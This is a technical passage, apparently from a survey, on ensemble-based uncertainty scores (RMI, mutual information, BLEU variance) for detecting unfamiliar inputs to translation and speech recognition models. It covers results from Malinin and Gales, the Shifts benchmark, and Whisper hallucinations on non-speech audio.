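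$B$ is the number of hypotheses and $T$ is a temperature. At $T=1$ the weights are proportional to the probabilities, so three hypotheses with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025 get weights of 76%, 19% and 5%. At $T=10$ the weights are 38%, 33% and 29%, so the less probable hypotheses count for much more.

Malinin and Gales describe this as a form of importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. But beam search returns the same hypotheses every time instead of sampling at random, and everything outside the beam gets a weight of zero. The proof that RMI converges applies to true samples from the ensemble, so it is still a reason to prefer RMI with a beam of 5, but it doesn't guarantee convergence.

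How much this matters depends on how much probability the beam contains. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, worked out a condition for a related score, the average dissimilarity between a model's answer and the other answers it might have given. Random sampling has no systematic error but varies from run to run. The beam doesn't vary, but it has a fixed error from the outputs it leaves out. They prove that the beam estimate is more accurate than $M$ random samples whenever the beam's total probability exceeds

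$$1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of hypotheses rather than ensemble members. For ten hypotheses the bar is 84%, and for five it is 78%. When one language model answered short trivia questions, 22.7% of the questions met the condition, and 30 to 40% of those with answers of three tokens or fewer did.

For a translated sentence, the beam's outputs will rarely cover close to the total probability that the proof requires. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, an output of 27 tokens would have a probability of about 6%, and five such outputs would cover less than 30%. The beam can still do better than sampling when it covers too little probability, as long as the outputs inside and outside it are similar, and it usually did on the trivia questions. The proof also assumes a score between 0 and 1, but RMI isn't limited to that range. The case for computing RMI from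 the beam in translation therefore depends on test results.

### The calculation step by step

For joint-sequence RMI with token-level averaging, the whole procedure is as follows.

1. Run beam search once on the input, averaging the members' token probabilities at every step, and keep the finished hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, record the probability that each member gave to each of its tokens. The search has already computed these.
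3. At each position, take the logarithm of the members' average probability and subtract the average of their logarithms. Add up the results along the hypothesis.
4. Divide the sum by the number of tokens in the hypothesis.
5. Compute the weights $\pi_b$ at the chosen temperature.
6. Multiply each hypothesis's value by its weight and add them up. The total is the disagreement score for the input.

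If one member gives a token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, step 3 yields $\ln 0.5 - \frac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.51. If both give it 0.5, step 3 yields 0. The result is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

For the chain-rule version, step 2 must keep every member's full distribution, and step 3 computes $C-H$ over the whole vocabulary. With ten members and 40,000 tokens, that is 400,000 probabilities per position instead of ten. Changing step 3 to $H-D$ gives the shortcut for mutual information, $C-D$ gives the shortcut for EPKL, and $H$ alone gives total uncertainty.

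### Dividing by length

Uncertainty adds up over the positions of an output, so a long, ordinary sentence can have a higher raw sum than a short, strange one. Step 4 removes this effect. Malinin and Gales measured how this step changes joint-sequence RMI, using a temperature of 10 for translation and 1 for speech. The in-distribution inputs averaged 27.0 words for the English-to-German models and 20.1 for the speech recognisers.

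| OOD input | Average words | AUROC, raw sum | AUROC, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: transcripts of spoken English | 20.1 | 66.4% | 75.0% |
| Translation: shuffled English | 27.0 | 92.1% | 96.5% |
| Translation: German | 28.2 | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| Translation: French | 32.1 | 87.7% | 79.6% |
| Speech: noisier story books | 17.8 | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| Speech: meetings | 7.1 | 86.9% | 97.4% |
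| Speech: French | 9.5 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Dividing by length helped everywhere except on French text, where it lowered detection performance by eight points. Malinin and Gales suggest that copying is the cause. A longer French sentence is more likely to contain at least one token that fails to copy, and the members disagree strongly on that token. A raw sum keeps this disagreement in full, while an average over the sentence reduces it.

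Sentence length could be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. The biggest gains came on meetings and spoken English, which are much shorter than the in-distribution inputs, so their raw sums were misleadingly low. French is the only input in the table that is much longer than the in-distribution sentences, and a vocabulary built for English and German probably also breaks French words into more pieces. Some of the 87.7% may therefore come from flagging long sentences, and a detector that does this would flag long English sentences too. We can't tell from the published averages how much of the loss each explanation accounts for, but a builder could check by comparing French and English inputs of equal length.

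One milder correction than dividing by length is to divide log-probabilities by $\left(\frac{5+L}{6}\right)^{0.6}$, a penalty that machine-translation systems use to rank hypotheses of different lengths. For $L = 25$ tokens, this divides by 2.6 instead of 25. Xiao and colleagues applied it to the log of the average probability that a dropout ensemble gave to the output, which measures total uncertainty.

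### Choosing the temperature

Raising the temperature in step 5 improved OOD detection for translation, especially with joint-sequence RMI, but worsened it for speech. Malinin and Gales therefore chose a temperature of 10 for translation and 1 for speech.

For German sentences given to the English-to-German models, joint-sequence RMI had an AUROC of 76.0% when it used only the top hypothesis and 89.2% when it used all five at a temperature of 10. The chain-rule version improved only from 80.1% to 82.1%. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the authors found the benefit of extra hypotheses disappointing, presumably because the top one received most of the weight.

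They tentatively attribute this to a difference in data uncertainty, since competing translations may be equally good and carry useful information, while competing transcriptions are mostly errors. However, they say the cause of the loss on speech is not entirely clear. A higher temperature badly hurt error detection, the task of deciding whether a particular output is wrong, in both translation and speech recognition. A system that detects both errors and out-of-distribution inputs should therefore compute a separate score for each.

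### Scores from sentence probabilities

Before RMI, researchers used simpler measures of how much an ensemble's members differ. One is the variance of the log-probability that the members give to the same output:

$$\mathrm{Var}_m\!\left[\frac{1}{L}\ln P(y\mid x,\theta_m)\right]$$

The variance of the members' log-probabilities needs only one number per member. It is closely related to joint-sequence RMI, because when the members differ only slightly on a token, the result of step 3 is about half the variance of their log-probabilities for that token. Malinin and Gales extended the variance from the top hypothesis to the whole beam, using the same weights $\pi_b$. This version usually did slightly worse than joint-sequence RMI, but came within about three points of it on most inputs.

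The variance of the members' probabilities is a much worse score than the variance of their length-normalised log-probabilities. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the output for a familiar sentence, and a millionth and a billionth to the output for an unfamiliar one. The probabilities for the unfamiliar sentence differ by a factor of a thousand, but their variance is practically zero, while the variance for the familiar sentence is 0.01. On French speech this score had an AUROC of 12.5%, so it usually ranked French as more familiar than English. Taking the $L$-th root of each probability raised the AUROC to 77.6%, and using length-normalised log-probabilities raised it to 98.4%.

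### Scores that compare the texts

The other early approach compares what the members write. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that the variance of a set of numbers depends only on the distances between pairs of them, so any distance between sentences can provide a variance for translations. They chose one minus BLEU, the measure of word overlap. With the scaling that Malinin and Gales use, apart from a constant factor, the BLEU variance is

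$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(1-\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\right)^2$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the output of member $i$'s own beam search. If two members' translations have a BLEU of 0.6 in both directions, the score is 0.16. If the translations are identical it is 0, whatever probabilities stand behind them. Xiao and colleagues also return the translation closest to all the others as the system's output, since a set of sentences has no average.

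Their formal definition draws both outputs of a pair from the same setting of the network's weights, which would measure how much one model's outputs vary. But in practice they compute the score by comparing outputs from different dropout masks, which does measure disagreement.

For speech, cross-WER replaces one minus BLEU with the word error rate of one ensemble member's transcript measured against another's. Both scores tend to be higher for longer outputs because they have more places to differ.

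Text comparison is the only option when the models' probabilities are unavailable, and the simplest when ensemble members use different tokenisers. One model may write "Haustür" as a single token and another as "Haus" and "tür", so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. If the interface allows it, each model can still score the finished text in its own tokens. That is enough to compute the variance of the log-probability across models, although part of that variance will come from the tokenisers.

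Malinin and Gales object that text comparison needs a separate beam search for every member. How much computation this adds depends on which output the system returns. A joint search already runs all the members at every step, so ten separate searches take roughly as much computation as one search with a ten-member ensemble. A system that returns the joint output has to do both, which takes about twice the computation. A system that returns the most central of the separate outputs, as Xiao and colleagues' does, can skip the joint search. If the models are behind a paid interface, the builder pays for every member's output.

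The bigger drawback of comparing only the output texts is that it ignores how confident each member was. Two members can produce the same sentence but assign it very different probabilities. On French input to the English-to-German models, BLEU variance had an AUROC of 46.8%, slightly worse than chance, while joint-sequence RMI had 79.6%. On recordings of meetings, the text-based score was much closer to RMI, at 95.9% against 97.4%.

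### Comparing meanings

BLEU also counts differences that don't matter. "Die Sitzung beginnt um zwölf" and "Das Treffen fängt mittags an" both mean that the meeting starts at noon, yet they share no words. Because good translations vary in wording, BLEU adds data uncertainty to a score that should exclude it. Conversely, dropping "nicht" (not) reverses a sentence's meaning but changes its BLEU score only a little.

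Recent work on language models compares meanings instead. Fadeeva and colleagues use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, and treat its probability as the similarity $s$ between two answers. Their basic score is the weighted dissimilarity between the answer $y_*$ that the model returned and the hypotheses in its beam:

$$\sum_{b} \pi_b\left(1 - s(y^{(b)}, y_*)\right)$$

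The weights are the ones from step 5, with the temperature set to 1. Comparing each hypothesis with the returned answer takes one call to the entailment model, so ten hypotheses take ten calls, while comparing all ten with each other in both directions takes 90.

They tested this with six language models on six sets of short questions, using the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well each score picked out the wrong answers. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. With ten random samples per question, meaning-based dissimilarity beat a score based on word overlap for five of the six models. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the ratios were 0.505 and 0.411. Using the beam instead of samples raised the 0.505 to 0.543.

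Some of this advantage probably comes from comparing each answer with the one returned, as dissimilarity does, and not only from measuring meaning. The word-overlap score compares all pairs of answers. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, beat word overlap for only four of the six models, and by just 0.414 to 0.411 for the same Llama model.

The gain from beam search may not carry over to translation. It was largest for answers of a few tokens, where 30 to 50% of random samples were duplicates, and became negligible at about seven tokens, which is shorter than most sentences. Translation would also require replacing an entailment model trained on English with one that handles the output language, and the new model might be unreliable on the garbled text that OOD inputs produce.

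Fadeeva and colleagues also use a single model, so their score measures how much that model's answers vary, whatever the reason. Measuring knowledge uncertainty requires comparing outputs from different members, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* does with its five LoRA adapters. If each member supplies several sampled outputs, a builder can also subtract the average dissimilarity within members from the average between members. Both averages reflect the task's ordinary variety, but only the average between members also includes their disagreement. The difference therefore estimates that disagreement, much as subtracting $D$ from $H$ gives mutual information.

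Computing the score takes many comparisons. Daheim and colleagues count them for a related task, choosing the best output from a pool. With five members and ten outputs each, comparing every output with every other takes 2,500 comparisons, while comparing outputs only within each member takes 500. A disagreement score can't be computed from those 500, because they leave out the comparisons between members. With BLEU, 2,500 comparisons are quick, but with an entailment model each one requires a pass through another neural network.

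## Results on machine translation

Researchers often test translation models on sentences in the wrong language, because a French sentence is clearly out-of-distribution for a model trained to translate from English. Tests with unusual English are harder to interpret, since the model may translate some of it well.

### Dutch sentences in a German-to-English model

Xiao and colleagues trained a Transformer on 4.6 million German-English sentence pairs from news commentary, web pages and the European Parliament. The model scored 33 BLEU on German news. They then gave it 3,000 Dutch sentences.

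For each sentence, the researchers ran beam search ten times with different dropout masks and computed the BLEU variance, which is the sum of (1 − BLEU)² over all 90 ordered pairs of translations. Multiplied by 100, this score ranges from 0 to 9,000. Among translations of 21 to 30 words, it averaged 1,614 for German sentences and 5,580 for Dutch ones. These averages correspond to a BLEU between two translations of the same sentence of roughly 0.58 for German and 0.21 for Dutch.

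The gap between Dutch and German scores was large at every length. Even the shortest Dutch group, with translations of up to ten words, averaged 4,772, while the highest average for any German group was 2,794. A histogram of the scores shows two distinct clusters, one for each language. Xiao and colleagues give no AUROC or FPR95 for this test, so there is no exact figure for how much the clusters overlap.

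To measure how useful the ranking was, they mixed 3,000 German sentences with the 3,000 Dutch ones, sorted them by uncertainty, and computed BLEU on the most certain part. With BLEU variance as the uncertainty score, the results for the most certain half were close to those on German alone, so the ranking had put most of the German sentences ahead of the Dutch. Two scores based on the probability of the output, one from a single model and one averaged over the dropout passes, did much worse.

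The published examples show why some scores are high. One Dutch sentence about debtor countries scored 8,617, and its sampled translations were long strings of nonsense with repeated fragments such as "rivalrivalrival". Each dropout mask produced different nonsense, so the translations had few words in common. A German sentence about a pilot project in Nevada scored 0, and the model translated it identically in all five published samples.

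BLEU variance was also high for some ordinary sentences. A German sentence meaning that vegan dishes are for everyone scored 3,122, above the average for German sentences of any length. The translations differed mostly in word choice, such as "basically" versus "essentially", so the score partly measured data uncertainty.

Xiao and colleagues call the Dutch test an extreme case because the whole input is in a language the model was never meant to translate. They say they are not trying to solve language detection, and a language identifier could keep out Dutch. They also tried a milder shift, training a model on 284,000 pairs of news commentary and testing it on speeches from the European Parliament. BLEU variance ranked those translations by quality better than the two probability scores did, but they did not test whether it could distinguish parliamentary sentences from news.

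The amount of training data matters too. When English-to-German models were trained on only 50,000 or 100,000 sentence pairs, BLEU variance was high across the entire news test set. A detector built on such a model would have less room to score unfamiliar inputs above ordinary ones.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input to English-to-German models

Malinin and Gales tested their ten-member ensemble with newstest14, a set of 3,003 English news sentences, as the in-distribution data. They used four kinds of OOD input:

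- transcripts of people reading English story books aloud;
- the same news sentences with their tokens in random order;
- the French versions of the same news sentences;
- the German versions.

The French and German sentences report the same news, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the results on them. The table gives AUROC. Total uncertainty is the joint-sequence estimate. RMI is the better of the joint-sequence and chain-rule estimates, which was the chain-rule estimate only for shuffled English.

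| OOD input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | RMI | BLEU variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken-English transcripts | 74.1% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Shuffled English | 82.7% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 80.8% |
| French | 21.7% | 65.2% | 79.6% | 46.8% |
| German | 34.9% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 36.1% |

Disagreement barely helped with the transcripts, where RMI was less than one point better than total uncertainty. Malinin and Gales say that spoken English is challenging to distinguish from written English. But a moderate AUROC on unfamiliar English isn't always a problem. On medical summaries, another OOD domain, their single English-to-German models averaged 29.9 BLEU, compared with 28.8 on news. BLEU isn't strictly comparable between test sets, but there is no sign in these scores that the change of domain hurt the translations.

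Shuffled English was the easiest out-of-distribution input to detect. The ensemble members had not learned to translate ungrammatical sentences, and their predictions differed. RMI improved on total uncertainty by 14 points.

Total uncertainty did far worse than chance on French and German. Reversing the score's sign to flag the *least* uncertain inputs would give an AUROC of 78.3% on French, but the same detector would score 17.3% on shuffled English and reject the ordinary sentences that are easiest for the models.

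### Why copying makes French look familiar

The ensemble copied both the French and the German input with high confidence, probably because its training data included some pairs in which the source was left untranslated. Each token of a copy is easy to predict from the input, whereas an English translation can be worded in several ways, so the copied sentence has lower total uncertainty than the real translation.

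A made-up example shows how disagreement can be higher for a copied French sentence than for a translated English one, even when total uncertainty is lower. Suppose that, at one position in the French sentence, nine members give the next French token a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.5. At one position in the English sentence's translation, five members give the chosen German token 0.75 and five give it 0.85. The average probabilities are 0.941 for the French token and 0.8 for the German one, so the French token contributes less to total uncertainty (0.061 against 0.223). It still contributes more to joint-sequence RMI (0.018 against 0.002), because one member's probability is far from those of the other nine.

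If the tenth member had also given the token a probability of 0.99, RMI would have been zero. RMI therefore works on copied sentences only to the extent that some members fail to copy some tokens or disagree about the other hypotheses in the beam.

Ensemble members that copy the same French sentence produce nearly the same text, so BLEU variance did worse than chance on both French and German. Replacing BLEU with word error rate gave 52.7% and 38.7%. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, BLEU variance separated the languages well. The two studies differ in translation direction, languages and type of ensemble, so the gap may not have a single cause. The sample outputs suggest one possible explanation, which is that the German-to-English model produced varied nonsense from Dutch, which is easy to detect by comparing texts, while the English-to-German models all copied the French.

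Other scores sometimes beat RMI on the copied inputs too. On French, computing RMI with sequence-level averaging raised the AUROC slightly, from 79.6% to 80.7%. The variance of the members' log-probabilities, without dividing by length, reached 89.4%, though some of that gain may come from French sentences being longer, as with the raw RMI sum. On German, the variance of the length-normalised probabilities reached 90.0%, just above RMI. But both variance scores did worse than RMI on the transcripts and on shuffled English, so a builder who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive still has reason to prefer RMI.

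Malinin and Gales also ran a preliminary test of an ensemble that takes less compute to train, made from the checkpoints saved after the last ten passes of one training run. Joint-sequence RMI did equally well on the transcripts, at 75.0%, and lost less than two points on shuffled English. It lost more where the models copied, falling from 79.6% to 73.2% on French and from 89.2% to 82.3% on German. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, which may be why their copying is more similar. Malinin and Gales still considered the small overall loss a pleasant surprise.

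RMI lost its advantage when the task was to find bad translations of ordinary English. On the news test set, Malinin and Gales used the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well each score identified translations with low BLEU. Total uncertainty reached 45.8% for English to German and 39.0% for English to French, while joint-sequence RMI reached 28.9% and 32.4%. They warn that BLEU is an imperfect measure here, because a good translation can share few words with the reference.

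### German input to English-to-French models

The English-to-French ensemble was trained on about nine times as many sentence pairs. The next table compares its joint-sequence scores on the same four inputs. RMI appears twice, computed once from the top hypothesis alone and once from all five in the beam.

| OOD input | Total uncertainty | RMI, top hypothesis | RMI, five hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
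| Spoken-English transcripts | 79.2% | 81.7% | 83.6% |
| Shuffled English | 92.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| French | 42.1% | 84.8% | 94.8% |
| German | 14.5% | 39.2% | 67.8% |

The English-to-French models detected the transcripts, shuffled English and French better than the English-to-German models did. Malinin and Gales suggest that the larger training set is the reason, though the two ensembles also differ in their target language. The English-to-French models were trained to produce French, but German was neither a source nor a target language in their training.

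German inputs were by far the hardest to detect. Among the information-theoretic scores, only joint-sequence RMI with several hypotheses did better than chance. RMI with the top hypothesis alone did worse than chance, and total uncertainty did far worse. Mutual information from the full beam scored 38.9%, and chain-rule RMI scored 45.4%.

The gain of nearly 29 points from the rest of the beam suggests that the useful disagreement was about the hypotheses that beam search ranked lower. The members seem to have agreed on the copy, which was probably the top hypothesis. A system that computes RMI from its final output alone would miss this disagreement. The gain also depends on the temperature of 10.

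An AUROC of 67.8% is still poor. Malinin and Gales suggest that when the input is in an unfamiliar language, copying is strong enough to drastically affect even the disagreement scores, and they conclude that builders need to eliminate the copying.

The pattern was similar for the English-to-German models, which detected French less well than German. In both cases, the harder language was neither the source nor the target language in training. The ensemble with the larger training set had the lower AUROC on its harder language, so more training data did not solve the problem.

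### Forcing the models not to copy

To test whether copying was the cause, Malinin and Gales supplied the whole output text instead of letting the models generate it, a method called forced decoding or teacher forcing. At each position, the members receive the input and the supplied tokens so far, and the program records the probabilities they give to the next token. Each input then has only one hypothesis.

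The tester could therefore pair any input with any output. For the English-to-German models, the in-distribution pairs were English news sentences with their German translations. The OOD pairs either changed both languages or used the same language on both sides, which imitates copying.

| Input | Supplied output | Total uncertainty, joint-sequence | RMI, chain-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 99.8% | 96.2% |
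| German | English | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| German | German | 11.3% | 67.1% |
| English | English | 58.3% | 82.7% |

When the supplied text was an English translation of a French or German input, the models could not copy the input, and almost any score detected the pair. Detection of French inputs by total uncertainty rose from 21.7% in ordinary decoding to 99.8%. When the supplied text repeated a German input, detection by total uncertainty was 11.3%, lower than in ordinary decoding. The English-to-French models behaved similarly, with detection by total uncertainty at 99.9% for German input with English output and 12.3% when the output repeated a French input.

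Malinin and Gales write that the effect is more severe when the model copies source-language text than when it copies target-language text, but most of their figures show the opposite. Using total uncertainty, the AUROC was 11.3% for repeated German and 58.3% for repeated English. Their proposed explanation, which fits the figures better, is that the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output, learned to produce German, so it assigns a high probability to fluent German text even when the input was already German.

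These results are good evidence that copying makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, but weaker evidence that detection would be easy without copying. Changing both languages prevents copying, but it also makes a model trained to write German assign probabilities to English, which might raise its uncertainty whatever the input was. A fairer control would pair an ordinary English input with a French translation, so that the output was in the wrong language without being a copy of the input. None of the published pairings does this.

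Forced decoding is also only a diagnostic, because a system in use has no translation to give the model. Malinin and Gales nevertheless conclude that, without copying, translation models would detect OOD inputs as easily as speech recognisers, which cannot copy their input because they receive sound and output text.

### Reddit comments in the Shifts benchmark

Shuffled sentences and texts in the wrong language are convenient tests, but translation services also receive English full of slang, spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and emojis. The English-to-Russian part of the *Shifts* benchmark (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) uses inputs of this kind. The benchmark also covers weather prediction and self-driving cars.

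The training data is a public collection of mainly parliamentary text and news. The benchmark has a development set, for tuning a method, and an evaluation set, for the final test. Each contains ordinary news and shifted text from Reddit. The development set uses 1,400 Reddit sentences from an earlier translation competition. The builders collected another 3,000 for the evaluation set. Professional translators at Yandex, a Russian technology company, corrected the English and translated it into Russian. Annotators also marked seven kinds of anomaly in the shifted sentences, so that researchers can analyse where a method fails.

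The baseline is an ensemble of three Transformer-big models. Its uncertainty score is the negative log-probability of the output, averaged over the five hypotheses in the beam. This score measures total uncertainty, so although the baseline uses an ensemble, it does not test disagreement.

| | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on news, ensemble | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| BLEU on Reddit, ensemble | 21.1 | 21.5 |
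| AUROC, single model | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| AUROC, ensemble | 69.3% | 80.1% |

The ensemble scored about nine to twelve BLEU points lower on Reddit text, so this shift seems to harm translation. Averaging three models improved detection by less than one point. Detection scores differed by about eleven points between the two test sets, although the task in both is to distinguish Reddit text from news. The sets use different news sources and different Reddit sentences, and either could explain the gap. A small advantage on one test set may therefore not carry over to another.

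The baseline does not show whether disagreement would detect Reddit text better. In the benchmark's weather classification task, disagreement scores reached about 84% AUROC, compared with about 65% to 67% for total uncertainty. The evidence from translation is less encouraging. Disagreement detected Reddit comments poorly in Fathullah and colleagues' tests, though their models and test sentences differed from those in the Shifts test.

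Malinin and colleagues also question whether separating in-distribution from shifted inputs is the right goal. They want uncertainty to rise with the likelihood and size of an error. To measure this, they replace the model's translations with human ones, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the average remaining error as a retention curve. The area under the curve shrinks if the translations improve or if the uncertainty score ranks the bad ones higher.

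By this measure, the ensemble again improved only slightly on a single model. The area fell from 33.2 to 32.9 on the development set and from 34.8 to 34.6 on the evaluation set. The ensemble also translated slightly better, so better uncertainty estimates may not account for all of the improvement.

### Large language models that translate

The ensembles in these tests consist of models built for one language pair. Many current translation systems instead use large language models trained on text in many languages. A French sentence is usually not OOD for such a model, so if a user pastes in French by mistake, the model may translate it. The standard wrong-language tests are therefore of little use for evaluating OOD detection in these systems. A useful replacement would need languages, dialects or kinds of text that are rare in the training data.

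Few recent studies seem to test disagreement on such systems, and the closest ones don't measure OOD detection. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still presents Malinin and Gales's work as an example of estimating knowledge uncertainty with an ensemble.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. It used five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5). The ten main tasks included German-to-English translation, question answering, summarisation and mathematics. The method needed only the generated text.

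Their score is a version of the earlier comparison of meanings within and between members, centred on the one model whose answer the system wants to check. It takes the average similarity among that model's own answers and subtracts their average similarity to the other models' answers:

$$U = \bar s_{\text{within}} - \bar s_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose a model always returns the same wrong translation. Its answers have a similarity of 1 to one another, but an average similarity of 0.6 to the other models' answers. The difference of 0.4 is a sign of a possible error that the model's own consistency would not reveal.

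Hamidieh and colleagues compared sampling two answers from each of five models with sampling ten from the model under test, so both methods used ten samples. Across the ten tasks, adding the disagreement between models to the model's own variability separated right from wrong answers better than the variability alone. The benefit was greatest when a model was consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least variability, the models disagreed significantly more on the wrong ones than on the right ones.

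They report that disagreement is most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, including translation. Most sentences have several good translations, but comparing the translations by meaning reduces this problem.

Copied sentences caused a similar difficulty for the older translation models, whose output was confident and wrong. But Hamidieh and colleagues test whether disagreement finds wrong answers to ordinary questions and wrong translations of ordinary German. The language model Llama 3 70B judged which answers were correct. Their test doesn't establish how the score would rank unfamiliar inputs, and a detector could do well on it while missing a text that all five models misunderstood.

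*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures uncertainty in translation, but within single models. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families translated ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. All the translations of a sentence were pooled and grouped by meaning, and each model's uncertainty was measured by how widely its translations were spread over the groups. A model that recognises an ambiguity should produce translations with more than one meaning.

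That spread is data uncertainty, because the sentence itself has several readings. A researcher could also estimate disagreement by computing mutual information over the same groups, using meanings instead of tokens. Even then, the result would describe ambiguous sentences and closely related models, and would not test whether disagreement detects OOD text.

Model size may also affect the results. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, find that disagreement within an ensemble shrinks as its members get larger, following a power law. It also shrinks when the members share more of their training before they separate, which is a particular concern for LoRA ensembles built on one pretrained model. They did not test translation, and less disagreement need not mean worse detection. If the scores fell uniformly, the AUROC would not change,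 but a threshold chosen for smaller models would accept too many out-of-distribution inputs.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues think the same results support using ensembles. Some of a model's error comes from its limited capacity, and disagreement among models with the same limits cannot reveal it. They find that this hidden error shrinks faster than the disagreement as models grow, so an ensemble should capture a growing share of the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. They conclude that diverse ensembles are a promising way to estimate uncertainty at larger scales, where enlarging an ensemble also becomes more competitive with training a single bigger model.

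## Results on speech recognition

Speech recognisers can't copy their input, as translation models can. Malinin and Gales tested both kinds of model and found most unfamiliar recordings much easier to detect than text in an unfamiliar language. However, they trained their recognisers only on English audiobooks, while many recognisers now in use were trained on dozens of languages.

### Six recognisers trained on audiobooks

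The in-distribution inputs were the 2,620 clips of LibriSpeech test-clean. The OOD inputs were 2,939 noisier clips from the same collection, 12,643 clips of meetings, and 14,760 clips of people reading French aloud. In the table, total uncertainty and RMI are joint-sequence estimates from a beam of 20 hypotheses, and cross-WER compares only the members' transcripts. The last three columns give AUROC.

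| Recordings | Ensemble's word error rate | Total uncertainty | RMI | Cross-WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean story books (in-distribution) | 4.2% | – | – | – |
| Noisier story books | 11.3% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Meetings | 50.4% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| French | not given | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The best AUROC from any score was 77.0% on the noisier story books, 97.9% on meetings and 99.9% on French. As the recordings became less like the training data, detection improved and the ensemble's transcripts got worse. The transcripts of meetings had about one error for every two words spoken.

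Malinin and Gales report that 55% to 75% of the LibriSpeech test clips had a word error rate of 10% or less. The recognisers therefore transcribed many of the "OOD" clips well, which makes the 77% on noisier story books less disappointing.

The choice of score made little difference. Total uncertainty and RMI were within half a point of each other on every test set, and cross-WER trailed by at most about five points. The lower-ranked hypotheses also added little. On meetings, total uncertainty reached 97.6% with the top hypothesis alone.

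The exception was mutual information with sequence-level averaging, which reached only 89.7% on French. When the ensemble also used sequence-level averaging to generate the transcripts, the figure fell to 38.9%, while RMI stayed at 99.9%. The same combination had done badly on shuffled English.

### Why total uncertainty was enough

Malinin and Gales attribute the result to the type of input. Audio carries information about the speaker, the language, the background noise and the recording conditions as well as the words, so a speech recognition model has more signs that an input is unfamiliar than a translation model, which receives only a string of tokens.

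They also point to the low data uncertainty of speech. If total uncertainty is close to zero on familiar audio, almost any increase suggests that the input is unfamiliar, and there is little data uncertainty for a disagreement score to remove.

Total uncertainty also has an advantage for flagging noisy recordings. If a slamming door hides a word, the uncertainty about that word is data uncertainty, which total uncertainty includes and a disagreement score is designed to exclude.

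Malinin and Gales measured the detection scores and word error rates. They also plotted the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen tokens, which were lower on meetings and French than on story books. Their explanation of why the scores differ so little is a conjecture, which they call only "likely". No experiment removed the cues about recording conditions while keeping the language the same, or the reverse.

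The French clips differed from the LibriSpeech clips in more than language. They came from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves, and were compressed MP3s, while the LibriSpeech files were lossless. The 99.9% may therefore partly reflect differences in microphones and compression. English clips from Common Voice would have been a good control, since they would have differed from the French clips only in language.

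Total uncertainty also did better than joint-sequence RMI at finding bad transcripts. Its prediction-rejection ratio was 71.7% on noisier story books and 66.8% on meetings, compared with 64.8% and 63.5% for RMI. For recognisers like these, better transcripts are a stronger reason to run an ensemble than its disagreement is.

### Recognisers trained on many languages

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) transcribes 99 languages, including French. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested the large-v3 version on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The character error rate was 7.5% for a typical language and below 15% for 35 of the 58. French is no longer a useful OOD test for such a model, or for large language models that translate. Better tests would use languages missing from Whisper's training data, accents that the data covers poorly, impaired speech, or audio with no speech.

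The members of an ensemble may also be trained on different languages. Canary-1B-v2, a recogniser from Nvidia, covers 25 languages, and Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600. An ensemble of Whisper and Canary would probably disagree on Japanese, which only Whisper was trained to transcribe. The detector would then reject Japanese clips that Whisper can handle. High disagreement in a mixed ensemble may therefore mean only that the input is unlike the weakest member's training data.

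Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper large-v2 that developers had tuned for Malay. On English audiobooks, its word error rate was 3.5%, the same as large-v3's. On a typical one of the 58 languages, its character error rate was 105%, meaning it made more errors than there were characters to transcribe. A builder who tested the tuned model only on English would not notice that it had lost most of its other languages.

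### Text invented from silence and noise

When a recording contains no speech, Whisper often returns a fluent sentence instead of an empty transcript, an error researchers call hallucination. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. The model returned words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

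"Thank you" made up 25% of the invented text and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Barański and colleagues trace these phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Clip length had a large effect. In a smaller test with 200 sounds cut or extended to fixed lengths, Whisper returned text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

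Zolkepli found higher rates for large-v3. The table gives the share of clips for which each model returned words. The last column shows results for a smaller Whisper model that developers tuned for Malay on data that included non-speech audio.

| Clips without speech | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Malay-tuned Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
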